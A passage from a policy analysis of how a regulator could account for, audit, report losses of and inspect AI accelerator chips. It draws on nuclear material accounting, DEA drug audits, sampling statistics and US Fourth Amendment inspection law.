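Accounting can also catch a loss that other systems miss. At the Thorp reprocessing plant in England, a broken pipe leaked 83 cubic meters of solution containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium. Several safety indicators were malfunctioning, and the accounting staff found the first sign of the leak in March 2005, about eight months after it began, when their figures did not match the incoming fuel. The plutonium was still inside the building, but for most of those eight months the accounts would have looked much the same if someone had taken it.

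The most famous American case involved the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC), which made reactor fuel from highly enriched uranium in Apollo, Pennsylvania. In 1965 the Atomic Energy Commission found that roughly 90 kilograms of the uranium was unaccounted for. Some officials suspected that insiders had passed it to Israel's weapons program. The company's founder, Zalman Shapiro, denied this, and others blamed waste, contaminated equipment and poor records. The GAO published a report on the affair in 1978, subtitled *13 Years of Contradiction and Confusion*. Investigators never proved either explanation, and nobody was charged.

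Inventory differences can also raise suspicions that the evidence doesn't support. The IAEA calls such a difference "material unaccounted for", which is easy to read as an admission of theft. Nuclear Engineering International's *Dounreay clarifies accounting errors* reports that a review of the Scottish nuclear site found no evidence that anyone had stolen or diverted highly enriched uranium. The reviewers attributed the suspicion to a misreading of accounting terms in 30-year-old reports. Some of the uranium had spilled into concrete floors, which workers later dug up.

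### The DEA counts tablets

DEA investigators use the same balance in accountability audits. A pharmacy must count its controlled drugs when it first stocks them and at least every two years after that. The count must be exact for Schedule I and II drugs. For less restricted drugs, the pharmacist can usually estimate the contents of an opened bottle, unless it holds more than 1,000 tablets or capsules.

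The investigators usually choose a few drugs that sell well on the street and start from an earlier inventory. They add the pharmacy's purchases and subtract what it dispensed, returned or destroyed. They then count what is on the shelf. In the table at the start of this section, the pharmacy should have 2,500 oxycodone tablets but has only 1,900. Measurement error cannot explain the missing 600. A surplus counts against the pharmacy too, because it shows that the records are wrong.

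A shortage of 600 tablets can result from recordkeeping errors as well as theft. A pharmacist may have entered a prescription for 60 tablets as 30, or filed an invoice under the wrong drug. The DEA doesn't have to establish the cause, because a registrant has a legal duty to keep complete and accurate records, and the shortage shows a breach of that duty. The nuclear rules are more lenient, because even a well-run plant's records will rarely match its measured material to the gram.

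The audit is weakest at checking removals. If an employee stole 600 tablets and forged prescriptions to cover them, the balance would still come to zero. Investigators would have to ask the doctors named on the prescriptions whether they had written them. A data center could similarly hide missing chips by recording them as scrapped, so a chip registry would need evidence for every removal.

Tablets are also interchangeable. A pharmacist who knows that investigators are coming could borrow 600 from a friend's pharmacy and return them the next day. The count would match the records, and nothing on a tablet would show which pharmacy had bought it.

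### Counting chips with names

Each chip has its own identity, so a registry can compare the list of registered chips with the list of chips on site, as well as the two totals. In the invented data center, the totals differ by 60. Comparing the lists might show that 103 registered chips are absent and 43 unregistered ones are present. The totals alone would not reveal this, because the 43 unregistered chips offset 43 of the absent ones.

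Most of these discrepancies would probably have dull explanations. Suppose an investigation of the 103 absent chips finds the following:

- 20 are present, but a clerk mistyped their identities, so they also appear among the unregistered chips;
- 23 failed, and the supplier sent replacements that nobody registered;
- 55 are at a repair firm, and nobody recorded their departure;
- 5 have no explanation.

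The 20 chips with mistyped serial numbers and the 23 replacements account for all 43 chips on site that did not match the records. The regulator needs to know about the five chips at the end of the list, which a bulk balance could not have isolated. An equally careful investigation at the uranium plant might end with the conclusion that a discrepancy was probably measurement error.

The NRC's test for closing an alarm would work well here. The data center would need a receipt from the repair firm that lists the missing chips' identities, and saying that they are probably out for repair would not be enough. Chips fail often enough that a large site will always have some away for repair, so this paperwork would be routine, and repair would be the most convenient excuse for an owner who wanted to hide a sale.

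A chip registry should also treat unexplained losses differently from a uranium plant, which writes them off when it adjusts its books. A registry can correct the site's total and still keep the five identities on a list of missing chips. If one turns up in another data center two years later, the inspectors will be able to tell where it came from, which they couldn't do with lost uranium powder.

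The NRC's procedural rules carry over to chips with little change. Accounting staff must be independent of production staff, and the inventory must list every item exactly once. A data center that counts one hall on Monday and another on Tuesday could count the same chips twice if someone moved them overnight. Electronic identities reveal the double count automatically, because the same identity appears in both halls' records.

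Counting chips every six months would be too infrequent. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Unsafeguardable enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel* gives the IAEA's goal for detecting the diversion of unirradiated plutonium as one month. The comparable period for chips is about 23 days, the time a thousand H100s need to reach the training limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. An owner could move a thousand chips to a secret site in January and return them well before a count in July, and the count would still match the records.

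### Is it the registered chip?

Item accounting depends on knowing that the object on the rack is the one in the register. Smugglers can move serial-number stickers, so an inspector would test the secret key inside the chip instead. The manufacturer gives the registry the matching public key. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the secret key, and the inspector's software checks the signature against the public key. A recording of an earlier reply won't work, because the number is different every time.

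This proves that something with the secret key answered, but not necessarily that it was the chip in the rack. A dishonest operator could install a dummy server that passes the inspector's number over the internet to the real chip in another country and sends back the reply. The inspector can block this by disconnecting the server from the network before the test.

The more serious problem is that someone could extract a chip's key. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider this the main security weakness of chips that report their own location. In an on-site check, a dummy with a stolen key would pass the signature test even with the network cable unplugged. The inspector could also test the hardware itself, for example with a large calculation that only a working accelerator could finish in a few seconds. This would expose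 a dummy with no accelerator inside, but it might not expose an older accelerator carrying a newer one's key unless the inspector measured its speed carefully.

Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could start immediately. Inspectors would count the chips in each data center and install cameras to make sure none left. The IAEA uses cameras and seals for the same reason. Under the NRC's rules, a plant can rely on an earlier measurement of a can of nuclear material if a tamper-evident seal shows nobody has opened it since. Sealing a server could similarly let an inspector check one seal instead of eight chips. But technicians have to open servers for repairs, and someone would have to witness the repair or replace the seal afterwards.

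### How many chips to check

Software can ask every chip in a data center to identify itself, but inspectors who have to open servers and disconnect cables can check only a sample, since each visit costs money. Suppose the register lists N chips at a site, D of them are missing, and the inspectors choose n at random. Each missing chip has a chance of n/N of being in the sample and 1 − n/N of escaping it. The chance that all D escape is about (1 − n/N)^D. If β is the chance of missing the loss that the inspectors are willing to accept, the sample they need is:

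n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/D))

The results for a site with 100,000 registered chips and β = 0.05 are:

| Chips missing | Chips to check | Share of the site |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 299 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 2,951 | 3% |
| 10 | 25,887 | 26% |
| 1 | 95,000 | 95% |

Detecting a large loss takes far fewer checks than detecting a small one. A regulator who worries about an illegal cluster of 1,000 chips can manage with a few hundred checks, while one who wants to know about every stolen chip needs nearly a full count. Greater confidence requires comparatively few extra checks. Reducing β from 5% to 1% raises the sample for 1,000 missing chips from 299 to about 460.

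The NRC already relies on sampling for sealed items at Category I plants. The sampling plan must have at least a 99% chance of detecting the loss of items that total five formula kilograms. For the most sensitive items in a vault, the plant has to repeat the check every 30 days. If a vault holds 2,000 cans with half a formula kilogram in each, a thief would need ten cans to reach that total, and the plant would have to check about 740. The chip table looks less demanding mainly because a thousand chips are a much bigger share of the chips at the site than ten cans are of the cans in the vault.

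The NRC sets the size of loss that matters at five formula kilograms across a whole plant. A chip regulator should set it across the whole country. Suppose an owner with 100 data centers, each with 100,000 chips, secretly removes ten chips from each to build a cluster of 1,000. Checking 300 chips at one site would have a 3% chance of finding any missing, but checking 300 at each of the 100 sites would have about a 95% chance. That would take 30,000 checks, compared with 2.6 million to reliably detect a ten-chip loss at every site separately.

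The sample would find only about three of the thousand missing chips, so the inspectors would have to take each one seriously. Clerical errors do the most harm here, because if one register entry in a thousand is wrong, the same 30,000 checks will also turn up about 30 innocent discrepancies. An inspector who assumes that every missing chip is a clerical error will be right about 90% of the time and will miss the cluster. Clerical errors create the same kind of false alarm as measurement errors at a uranium plant, but the inspector can follow each chip's history until the matter is settled.

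The formula also assumes that every chip has the same chance of selection. The inspectors must therefore choose the chips, and the owner must not learn the choice in time to move chips around. It is easier to select whole eight-chip servers and check every chip in each. At a site with 12,500 such servers, checking 296 gives a 95% chance of detecting the removal of 125 complete servers, or 1,000 chips. If the owner has instead taken one chip from each of 1,000 servers, checking about 38 servers gives the same chance of detection.

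Checking a sample of chips from the register can reveal only registered chips that are missing from the site. To find unregistered chips, inspectors have to choose racks from the floor plan and check whether every chip in them is registered. Financial auditors test warehouse inventory in both directions for the same reason. Neither test will find unregistered chips in a room that the floor plan omits.

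### Sampling for use instead of presence

Shavit's 2023 proposal also uses random samples, but to find chips used in a forbidden training run. Each chip would occasionally save a record of the weights in its memory. Inspectors would read the records from the sampled chips and compare them with a training history supplied by the owner. The same formula applies, with D as the number of chips used in the run. At a site with 100,000 chips, detecting a run on 1,000 of them would require a sample of about 299 if every chip in the run had saved a usable record. If only half had, the sample would need to be about 600.

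Shavit's method can catch an owner who breaks the limit using chips that never left their racks, which no inventory can do. It needs tamper-resistant firmware, whereas counting needs only a list of chips and access to the building. Inspectors could do both with one sample of chips, because an owner who cannot produce a selected chip has already failed the check.

Scher and Thiergart describe another way to check use, called "compute accounting". A data center would keep a register of what its chips had done, and inspectors would verify as much of it as they could, for example by re-running some of the declared jobs. The owner would then have to show that the unverified hours were too few for a violation. This is in effect an inventory balance in chip-hours, and it shares the main difficulty of bulk accounting because inspectors can verify only part of the total.

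A site with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. At half the chips' rated speed, reaching the draft treaty's training limit takes about 556,000 chip-hours, or 0.8% of that total. Even if inspectors could verify 99% of the month's chip-hours, the 720,000 left unexplained would be enough for a prohibited training run.

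## Reporting losses, thefts and disposals

A chip registry law has to require owners to report missing chips to the regulator and set a deadline for doing so. The NRC and the DEA both require the holder to report losses, and both count the deadline from when the holder discovers the loss. They differ on how large a loss must be before the holder has to report it.

### The duties side by side

Anyone who holds at least one gram of plutonium, uranium-233 or uranium-235 must phone the NRC within an hour of discovering a loss, theft or attempted theft, according to the eCFR's *General Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements*. The rule exempts inventory differences and measured waste. Without that exemption, a plant that processes uranium powder would have to phone after almost every count. A chip registry needs such an exemption much less, because staff can count chips exactly.

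The NRC's general rule for radioactive material, in the eCFR's *Reports*, requires a license holder to phone immediately about a large missing quantity if people outside the controlled area could be exposed to it. For a smaller quantity, the holder has 30 days to search and phones only if the material is still missing. The thresholds are 1,000 times and 10 times an amount listed for each isotope, respectively. NRC enforcement guidance describes a lost iodine-125 source of 0.7 millicuries, which is 700 times the listed amount, so the 30-day limit applied. The Health Physics Society lists several 2026 proposals that would amend this part of the regulations.

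Drug registrants must report every theft but only "significant" losses. The eCFR's *Other security controls for practitioners* gives six factors for a pharmacy or doctor to consider:

- the quantity lost, compared with the type of business;
- which drugs are missing;
- whether the loss can be linked to particular people or activities;
- any pattern of losses over time, and what came of efforts to explain them;
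- whether the drugs are likely candidates for diversion;
- local trends in diversion.

| | What triggers a report | First notice | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special nuclear material, 1 g or more | Loss, theft, diversion or an attempt | NRC, by phone, within 1 hour of discovery | Loss appears in the next material balance report |
| Radioactive material, larger amounts | Material missing and a possible risk of exposure | NRC, by phone, immediately | Written report within 30 days of the call |
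| Radioactive material, smaller amounts | Material still missing after a search | NRC, by phone, within 30 days | Written report within 30 days of the call |
| Controlled drugs | Theft or significant loss | DEA field office, in writing, within 1 business day of discovery | Form 106, online, within 45 days of discovery |
| Exported chips, 2025 bill | Credible information about a wrong location, wrong user or tampering | BIS, "promptly" | None specified |
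| Exported chips, 2026 amendment | A security mechanism fails to confirm that nobody has illegally diverted the chip | BIS, after reasonable time to verify or repair, if Commerce adopts the rule | Left to Commerce |

The DEA has refused to replace the six factors with a numerical threshold, arguing in *Reporting Theft or Significant Loss of Controlled Substances* (2023) that a loss can be serious for one registrant and trivial for another. A manufacturer may lose a little powder in every batch through mixing or changes in the air. A pharmacy that repeatedly loses a few tablets may have a thief on the staff, and must report the losses once they are significant in total. This approach is sensible, but it lets registrants decide whether their own losses are significant. A chip registry could avoid this problem by requiring a report on every missing chip, since each is individually identifiable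 and worth about $30,000.

Both regimes are weak on what counts as discovering a loss. The DEA acknowledges that registrants discover losses in stages, and in 2023 it put off defining "discovery". A pharmacist who notices a short count on Monday, recounts on Wednesday and checks the invoices on Friday could plausibly claim any of those dates. A company with something to hide could delay the date indefinitely by continuing to investigate. Chips that report electronically offer a better starting point for the reporting deadline, because the registry can record the time of the first missed reply.

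A chain drugstore association and two individuals asked the DEA to merge its one-day notice of a theft or loss with the full form that follows. The agency kept both, because the notice lets investigators act at once and the later form gives the registrant time to find out what happened. After objections, it extended the proposed deadline for the form from 15 days to 45. Mazina (2025), in *Important requirements when reporting drug theft to DEA*, describes pharmacies that file the full form within a day but never send the separate notice to the field office. Mazina is a lawyer who was representing one such pharmacy after it was cited for a reporting error. A chip registry could use a single online entry that the holder opens on the first day and completes later.

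The NRC's *Adjustment of Civil Penalties for Inflation for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) sets the maximum fine at $372,240 per violation per day. The NRC's *Base Civil Penalties for Loss, Abandonment, or Improper Transfer or Disposal* introduced separate base fines for lost sources, and the agency can also base a fine on what proper disposal would have cost. Otherwise a company might save money by dumping an old source and calling it lost. The Controlled Substances Act sets a much lower civil penalty for negligently failing to file a report, up to $10,000 before adjustment for inflation, though the DEA can also revoke the registration.

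The resale price of chips creates the temptation, so a fine should rise with the value of the missing chips. Huizenga's June 2026 amendment to the defense bill would do this by treating violations of its chip rules as violations of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows civil fines of up to twice the transaction's value and prison for willful violations.

### What drug loss reports show

The DEA receives about 33,000 theft and loss reports a year. *DEA Reporting Requirements, Reporting Tools, & Drug Trends* (Dorsey, 2025), a presentation for the agency, gives figures for 2023 and 2024 that total 65,866. The table breaks down the 65,333 of these reports that came from the five types of business that file the most.

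| Type of loss | Reports, 2023–2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lost in transit | 21,602 | 33% |
| Packaging discrepancy | 19,873 | 30% |
| Theft by an employee, proven or suspected | 12,158 | 19% |
| Theft by a customer or other outsider, reported by reverse distributors | 8,139 | 12% |
| Everything else | 3,561 | 5% |

Nearly two-thirds of the reports are about missing parcels or packages with the wrong contents. Some of these are thefts, but it is often impossible to tell which from the report. The DEA's *Pharmacy Burglary and Armed Robbery Theft Reports of Controlled Substances* warns that a reported theft or loss doesn't necessarily mean illicit use.

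According to the same page, nobody can calculate how much of the missing medicine turns up again, because registrants have no duty to report its recovery. The NRC's general rule is better. The written report must give the material's probable whereabouts and the steps taken to recover it, and the license holder must send any substantial new information within 30 days of learning it. A chip registry should copy this and keep the entry for a missing chip open until someone finds the chip or proves its destruction.

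Reporting is also uneven. In 2023 and 2024, 32% of pharmacies in Delaware reported a theft, compared with 23% in California, 9% in New York and 3% in Puerto Rico. Crime alone seems unlikely to explain this range, and some pharmacies probably report more readily than others. If so, an analyst who treats a high number of reports as a sign of bad security may penalize pharmacies for reporting honestly.

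Some entries are plainly wrong. The Data Liberation Project, which obtained the DEA's loss data, found that Nebraska pharmacies had reported burglars taking about 6.6 billion units of controlled drugs in the first nine months of 2022. Pharmacies and other retail registrants nationwide bought about 6.5 billion doses of oxycodone and hydrocodone that year. A check against the pharmacy's own purchases would have caught the mistake at entry. A chip registry can do better by accepting loss reports only for chips on the holder's account.

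### Closing the account on destroyed goods

Destroyed items must be removed from inventory records, so someone can hide a theft by reporting the stolen items as destroyed. When a registrant destroys its own drugs, the DEA therefore requires two of the registrant's employees to witness the destruction and sign a record of it, Form 41. The drugs must be made "non-retrievable", meaning that nobody could practically use them again. Most pharmacies instead send unwanted stock to a reverse distributor, which records its arrival and generally has 30 days to destroy it.

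This handover produces many discrepancies. Reverse distributors filed 18,384 of the two years' loss reports, or 28%, and their reports rose by 24% between 2023 and 2024. Nearly all concerned packaging discrepancies or theft by outsiders. A likely explanation is that the distributors open returned packages and find fewer tablets than the paperwork lists. If so, the second count reveals shortages that would have gone unnoticed if the pharmacy had declared the stock destroyed.

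Staff at nuclear plants measure the uranium or plutonium in waste and subtract that amount from the books, because the material leaves in contaminated rags, filters and liquids and can't simply be counted. The eCFR requires a transaction report for any such adjustment, and license holders without a full accounting system must keep their receipt and inventory records for three years after disposal. Measurement is the weak point, as Japan's disputed estimate of the plutonium in Tokai's liquid waste showed.

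A chip registry could require disposal reports, as the NRC does for sealed radioactive sources, and witnesses to the destruction, as the DEA does for drugs, but it should not accept two of the owner's employees as the witnesses. The DEA is mainly concerned with theft by staff, which a second employee makes harder. That safeguard is weaker when the owner is the suspect, because both witnesses work for the owner. An independent, registered recycler should instead receive the chips, identify each one and destroy both the processor and its memory. Inspectors could make unannounced visits to watch some of the shredding.

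### How many chips fail

Only about one oxycodone dose appears in the loss reports for every 1,100 sold to pharmacies and other retail registrants. Chips leave their registered sites far more often, for ordinary reasons. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, during which faulty GPUs caused 148 interruptions. If each meant a replacement, the annual rate would be:

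148 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 6.1%

Another 72 interruptions came from faults in the GPUs' memory, which sits in the same package as the processor. Including them raises the rate to 9.1%. Technicians can fix some faults with a restart, so there may have been fewer replacements than faults. These figures also come from one cluster running one demanding job, and newer chips may fail more or less often. The table therefore includes a lower rate of 2%. It shows what each rate would mean for a site with 100,000 chips if a repair or exchange takes six weeks.

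| Annual failure rate | Chips sent away in a year | Chips sent away in a week | Chips away on an average day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,000 | 38 | 230 |
| 6.1% | 6,100 | 117 | 700 |
| 9.1% | 9,100 | 175 | 1,050 |

At the middle rate, about 700 chips would be off-site on any given day. If they were secretly in working order and running together elsewhere, they could reach the draft treaty's training limit in about 33 days.

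An owner could also build a hidden cluster gradually. Declaring 1,000 working chips dead over a year would raise the site's apparent failure rate from 6.1% to 7.1%, which is less than the difference between the two readings of Meta's data. A regulator might question a 20% failure rate, but couldn't prove anything from 7%. If the owner spread the false failures over 100 sites, each site would report only ten, too few to show up in the statistics.

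Reports of repairs and scrapping need at least as much proof as reports of sales. A buyer named in a false sale has a reason to object, because the chip is added to their account. When an owner falsely reports scrapping a chip, no other account gains one, so nobody has a reason to dispute the report. For a repair, the registry should move the chip to the repair firm's account when the firm confirms its arrival, and expect a second report when the chip is returned, replaced or sent to a recycler.

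A chip that no longer works may be impossible to identify electronically, so an owner could keep a working chip and send back a dead one with the working chip's label on it. Factories could etch a permanent mark on the processor, which would be much harder to swap than a sticker. Manufacturers also have a reason to inspect warranty returns closely, because they have to provide expensive replacements for free. That reason disappears when the warranty expires, and owners are most likely to scrap old chips.

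### Waiting for evidence or for a missed check

Cotton's 2025 bill would have required Commerce to make license holders report when they obtained "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. The Huizenga amendment instead lets Commerce require a report whenever a security mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been illegally diverted to a destination of concern, once the holder has had reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. Commerce could also require a report when there is evidence of tampering.

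The second trigger catches more cases because it doesn't depend on what the holder learns. A smuggled chip that someone has unplugged or hidden behind a firewall produces no information, and an exporter that never asks about its customers may never hear of a problem. But the unplugged chip misses its next check, and under the amendment a missed check could be enough to trigger a report.

Chips also miss checks when they break or their network cables fail. Suppose that in one year 6,100 chips fail at a site of 100,000, thieves take another ten, and the owner hears about two of the thefts from other sources. Suppose also that staff can document 95% of the ordinary failures within the time allowed, and that the thieves can't fake a chip's reply to a check.

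| Trigger | Reports in a year | Thefts reported | Thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credible information | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Missed check, reported at once | 6,110 | 10 | 0 |
| Missed check, reported after time for repair | 315 | 10 | 0 |

With immediate reporting, investigators would find one theft in every 611 reports, and would probably stop looking carefully well before the end of the year. Allowing time for repair before a report is due would improve this to about one in 32. Most of the improvement comes from the paperwork for repairs and scrap, because each well-documented failure prevents a false alarm.

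The time allowed can't be long, though, since a thousand H100s could finish a prohibited run within a 30-day repair period. Under a two-speed rule like the NRC's, a data center might have 30 days to explain one silent chip but only a day to explain a hundred. At Meta's rate, a site with 100,000 chips would lose about 17 on an ordinary day, so a hundred at once would stand out. The regulator would also need to add up silent chips across an owner's sites and over several months, as the DEA does for tablets under its "pattern of losses" factor. Otherwise, the owner could avoid the one-day deadline by staying just below the daily figure.

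The amendment is narrower than Cotton's 2025 bill in other ways. It allows Commerce to require the reports but doesn't oblige it to. Cotton's bill would have required a report if a chip licensed for Malaysia turned up in Indonesia. The amendment might not cover that case unless Commerce had named Indonesia as a destination of concern. Neither version covers chips inside the United States.

A domestic registry would have a further problem with either trigger, because both rely on the holder to file a report. An owner who has moved chips to a secret site has credible information about where they are but could choose not to report it. The missed-check trigger is easier to adapt, since the server that runs the checks could alert the regulator directly, and the owner would then have to explain the missed check.

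Neither trigger covers chips that stay in place and respond to every check while their owner trains a prohibited model. As a small precedent for this case, the NRC requires an enrichment plant to phone within an hour of discovering that it has produced enriched uranium without authorization, even if no material is missing. A chip law could similarly require a cloud company to report within an hour of discovering that a customer was using its chips for an unapproved training run. This might work fairly well if the company and the customer are unrelated, but a developer that owns its data centers would have to report itself.

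## Inspectors' right of entry, staff and costs

An owner who has broken a training limit is unlikely to report it, so a regulator needs the right to enter a data center and check. The NRC's licenses give it the right to enter, while the DEA needs consent or a judge's warrant. Either method could work for chips, but a new chip regulator would probably have less freedom to inspect than the NRC has, because the Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches.

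### How nuclear and drug inspectors get in

An NRC license for special nuclear material requires the company holding it to let inspectors see the material and the premises at all reasonable times. A company that kept refusing could lose its license, and with it the right to hold any uranium or plutonium.

The NRC has also kept full-time, on-site resident inspectors at the two private plants in its top category: BWX Technologies in Lynchburg, Virginia, and Nuclear Fuel Services in Erwin, Tennessee. Each plant has to provide a free office and let the inspector in as quickly as its own staff, after the usual security and safety checks. Because the inspector works there full time, managers can't count on a gap between visits to hide something.

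The DEA has far too many registrants for that. Its investigators can enter "controlled premises" under the U.S. Code's *Powers of enforcement personnel* and the sections that follow it. Controlled premises are places where registrants may lawfully hold drugs or must keep records. An investigator states the purpose of the visit, shows credentials and a written notice, and then normally needs consent or an administrative warrant.

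Under the eCFR's *Administrative Inspections*, consent must be in writing wherever possible, with two witnesses. The person in charge confirms that they know they can refuse the inspection, that investigators can use incriminating finds in a prosecution, and that they can withdraw consent at any point during the visit. Investigators don't need a warrant when a business is applying for its first registration or when there is imminent danger to health or safety.

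If the pharmacy refuses, the investigator asks a judge for a warrant. "Probable cause" here means only a "valid public interest" in enforcing the drug laws that is sufficient to justify the inspection, so the application doesn't have to allege a crime. It must also give the date of the last inspection or say there has never been one, so a long gap may be the main argument for a warrant. Investigators must carry out the warrant during business hours and within ten days, unless the judge allows longer. A pharmacist who still refuses entry is breaking the law and can be arrested.

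Once inside, DEA investigators can count the stock, take samples and copy the required records. Without written consent, they can't inspect financial data, prices or any sales data except shipment records. This limit hinders the DEA fairly little, because investigators can usually detect a shortage from the tablets and shipping records. It would hinder a chip regulator much more, because electricity bills, rental contracts and payments between affiliates are some of the best evidence of an undeclared cluster. A chip law should therefore expressly let inspectors examine them.

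The definition of controlled premises would also cause trouble, because it doesn't cover secret drug laboratories, which police can search only with an ordinary warrant based on evidence of a crime. A chip law with the same definition would let inspectors into every declared data center but not undeclared ones. Congress could instead cover any building, registered or not, with more than, say, one megawatt of computing equipment. A thousand H100s in eight-chip servers draw about 1.25 megawatts before cooling, so they would exceed that limit if the owner kept them in one building.

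### The "closely regulated" exception

In 1967 the Supreme Court held that building inspectors need a warrant if the occupant objects. It soon made exceptions for liquor and firearms dealers, who had entered trades closely supervised by the government. Justia's *Searches and Inspections in Noncriminal Cases* traces how the Court then decided which other businesses qualified for the same exception.

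In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down federal workplace safety inspectors' power to enter almost any business in the country without a warrant. The Court found that the law covered too many ordinary firms and gave inspectors too much freedom to choose whom to visit and when. But it made administrative warrants easy to get. An inspector could obtain one without evidence of a violation by showing that the business had been chosen under a general inspection plan.

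Three years later, in *Donovan v. Dewey*, the Court allowed warrantless inspections of mines. Congress had set a minimum number of visits, four a year for underground mines, and had ruled out advance notice. If a mine owner refused entry, the government had to go to court, where the owner could object.

In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court extended the exception to automobile junkyards. Five plainclothes officers had entered Joseph Burger's yard in Brooklyn and asked for his license and his record of the cars and parts he held. He had neither. The officers copied identification numbers from several vehicles and parts, checked the numbers against a police computer and found that some of the items were stolen. An inspector who reads chip identities in a server hall and compares them with a registry would do much the same.

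The Court held that warrantless inspection of a closely regulated business is reasonable if it meets three conditions. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business, the inspections must be necessary to the scheme, and the law must limit their time, place and scope well enough to substitute for a warrant. The Court found that the junkyard law met all three. It considered surprise "crucial" because stolen parts move through a yard quickly.

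The Supreme Court stopped expanding the exception in *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel et al* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to police on demand, and an owner who refused risked six months in jail. The Court held, by five votes to four, that an owner must be able to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before facing a penalty. It also refused to treat hotels as a closely regulated industry. In 45 years it had recognized only four such industries: liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards. The majority wrote that although criminals can use hotels, hotels are not "intrinsically dangerous".

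Lower courts have been much more willing to allow warrantless inspections. *Warrantless Inspections of Businesses*, by the Institute for Justice, a law firm that opposes the trend, lists barbershops, funeral homes, banks and taxidermists among the trades where they have allowed them. But in a case about a Kansas dog kennel, the Tenth Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, sent the question of whether kennels qualify back for more facts. According to the Animal Legal & Historical Center, the relevant factors include any history of warrantless inspections, how extensive the regulation is and whether other jurisdictions regulate the business similarly.

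### Whether AI data centers would qualify

The best argument for allowing warrantless inspections of AI chips comes from *Dewey*. The Court said it would be absurd for an industry to escape warrantless inspection just because its regulation was new, and gave nuclear power as an example. A government could argue that a model trained past the legal limit might threaten the public as seriously as a badly run reactor. It could also argue that inspectors need surprise for the same reason as in *Burger*, because owners can move or disconnect chips quickly.

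*Patel* is the main obstacle to treating data centers as closely regulated. Most data centers store files, stream video or answer customers' questions, and are dangerous only when their chips are used in a particular way, so they look more like hotels than mines. The registry itself wouldn't help much. The Supreme Court remarked that Los Angeles had "wisely" not argued that its guest-register law made hotels closely regulated, and a chip law that relied on its own registration requirement to prove close regulation would invite the same response.

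If a domestic registry were the only special rule for data centers, it would therefore probably not qualify for warrantless inspections. A full licensing law for large clusters would have a better chance, because it would cover perhaps a few hundred sites and owners would know about the inspections before they built. A university department with 20 accelerators would still have a good case for demanding a warrant, since it would be much more like the ordinary businesses in *Barlow's*.

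### Writing a law that doesn't need the exception

Congress could avoid most of this uncertainty by providing for warrants from the start. The regulator could pick sites by lottery, with larger sites more likely to be picked, and ask a judge for a warrant for each one. The lottery would be the kind of general plan that *Barlow's* requires, because it leaves inspectors no discretion over whom to visit. Owners would also be unable to predict the visits.

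A judge can issue such a warrant without telling the owner, so inspectors can still arrive unannounced. In *Patel* the Court pointed out that officers who feared tampering could also guard the hotel register until a hearing. Inspectors could watch a data center's loading dock while a judge considered the owner's objections. That would keep the chips in place, but someone could still delete records remotely, so the law should also let the regulator order the owner to preserve records.

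The warrant should set out what inspectors may do, such as counting chips, testing their identities and reading specified records. Administrative warrants are a poor basis for a criminal investigation. In a 2025 immigration case, a federal court refused to issue one for a workplace raid because the government hadn't met the higher standard for a criminal search, according to Inside Privacy's *US District Court for the Southern District of Texas Denies Use of*. Under *Burger*, inspectors may report crimes they find during a proper inspection. But if they found a thousand chips missing and wanted to search the executives' offices for evidence to use at trial, they should get a criminal warrant first. The missing chips would probably be enough evidence to obtain it.

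Checking chips remotely might raise Fourth Amendment problems even though nobody enters the building. Maine requires lobster boats to carry GPS trackers, and a lobsterman who challenged the rule and lost in the lower courts asked the Supreme Court to hear his case. In a supporting brief, Milito, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Thompson v. Wilson*, urge the Court to consider whether the tracker is a trespass on the owner's property as well as whether it invades privacy. The privacy argument is weaker for chips, because tracking a chip bolted into a rack reveals much less about anyone's movements than tracking a boat. The trespass argument could still apply if the government made owners install tracking software on their servers.

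### Company secrets and customers' data

Counting chips reveals comparatively little, because an inspector needs to know each chip's identity and location but not what it is computing. A developer's chip total is still commercially sensitive, since a competitor could use it to estimate the size of the developer's next model. Federal employees who disclose trade secrets without authorization already commit a crime, but Congress would have to extend similar penalties to any private auditors and exempt the registry from public records requests.

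Checking what the chips compute is far more intrusive than counting them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) concludes that cloud companies can't currently verify a workload in detail without directly observing customers' code or data. An inspector who read a chip's memory might find a hospital's patient records or another company's unreleased model. A registry law could authorize counting first and require a separate, more specific warrant for any inspection that exposes customers' data.

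Even counting chips is harder in shared buildings. In a colocation center, one company owns the building and many tenants keep their own servers in locked cages. The landlord can let inspectors into the corridors but usually can't consent to a search of the tenants' cages, just as a hotel clerk can't consent to a search of a guest's room. A DEA-style visit by consent might therefore need twenty signatures. With a warrant that names the cages, inspectors could do the work in one visit.

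Inspectors could also interrupt a customer's work if they had to disconnect a server to test it, but large clusters already cope with such interruptions. The Meta cluster discussed earlier stopped about four times a day because of faults in its GPUs and their memory. Operators could take a sampled server offline at the next stop, as long as the inspectors stayed beside it until then.

Companies raise the same worry about location checks. Supporters of the Chip Security Act at the CAIS Action Fund, an AI safety advocacy group, reply that companies would keep the data and notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That arrangement makes sense when an American exporter is watching a foreign buyer. But a domestic registry couldn't count on owners to report themselves, so the regulator would need at least the list of chips that had missed a check.

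### Three very different inspectorates

The NRC, the DEA and BIS have adapted their inspections to very different numbers of sites. In this table, the NRC column covers only the agency's top category of fuel plants, and the BIS column covers checks abroad on all types of controlled goods, from machine tools to chips.

| | NRC | DEA | BIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who faces inspection | Two private plants | More than 2.2 million registrants | Foreign buyers of controlled US goods |
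| Inspectors | Residents at the plants, plus visiting specialists | Several hundred diversion investigators | About a dozen officers posted abroad, plus visiting agents |
| How often | All year | Yearly for the highest-risk firms, otherwise as needed | About 1,500 checks worldwide in fiscal 2023 |

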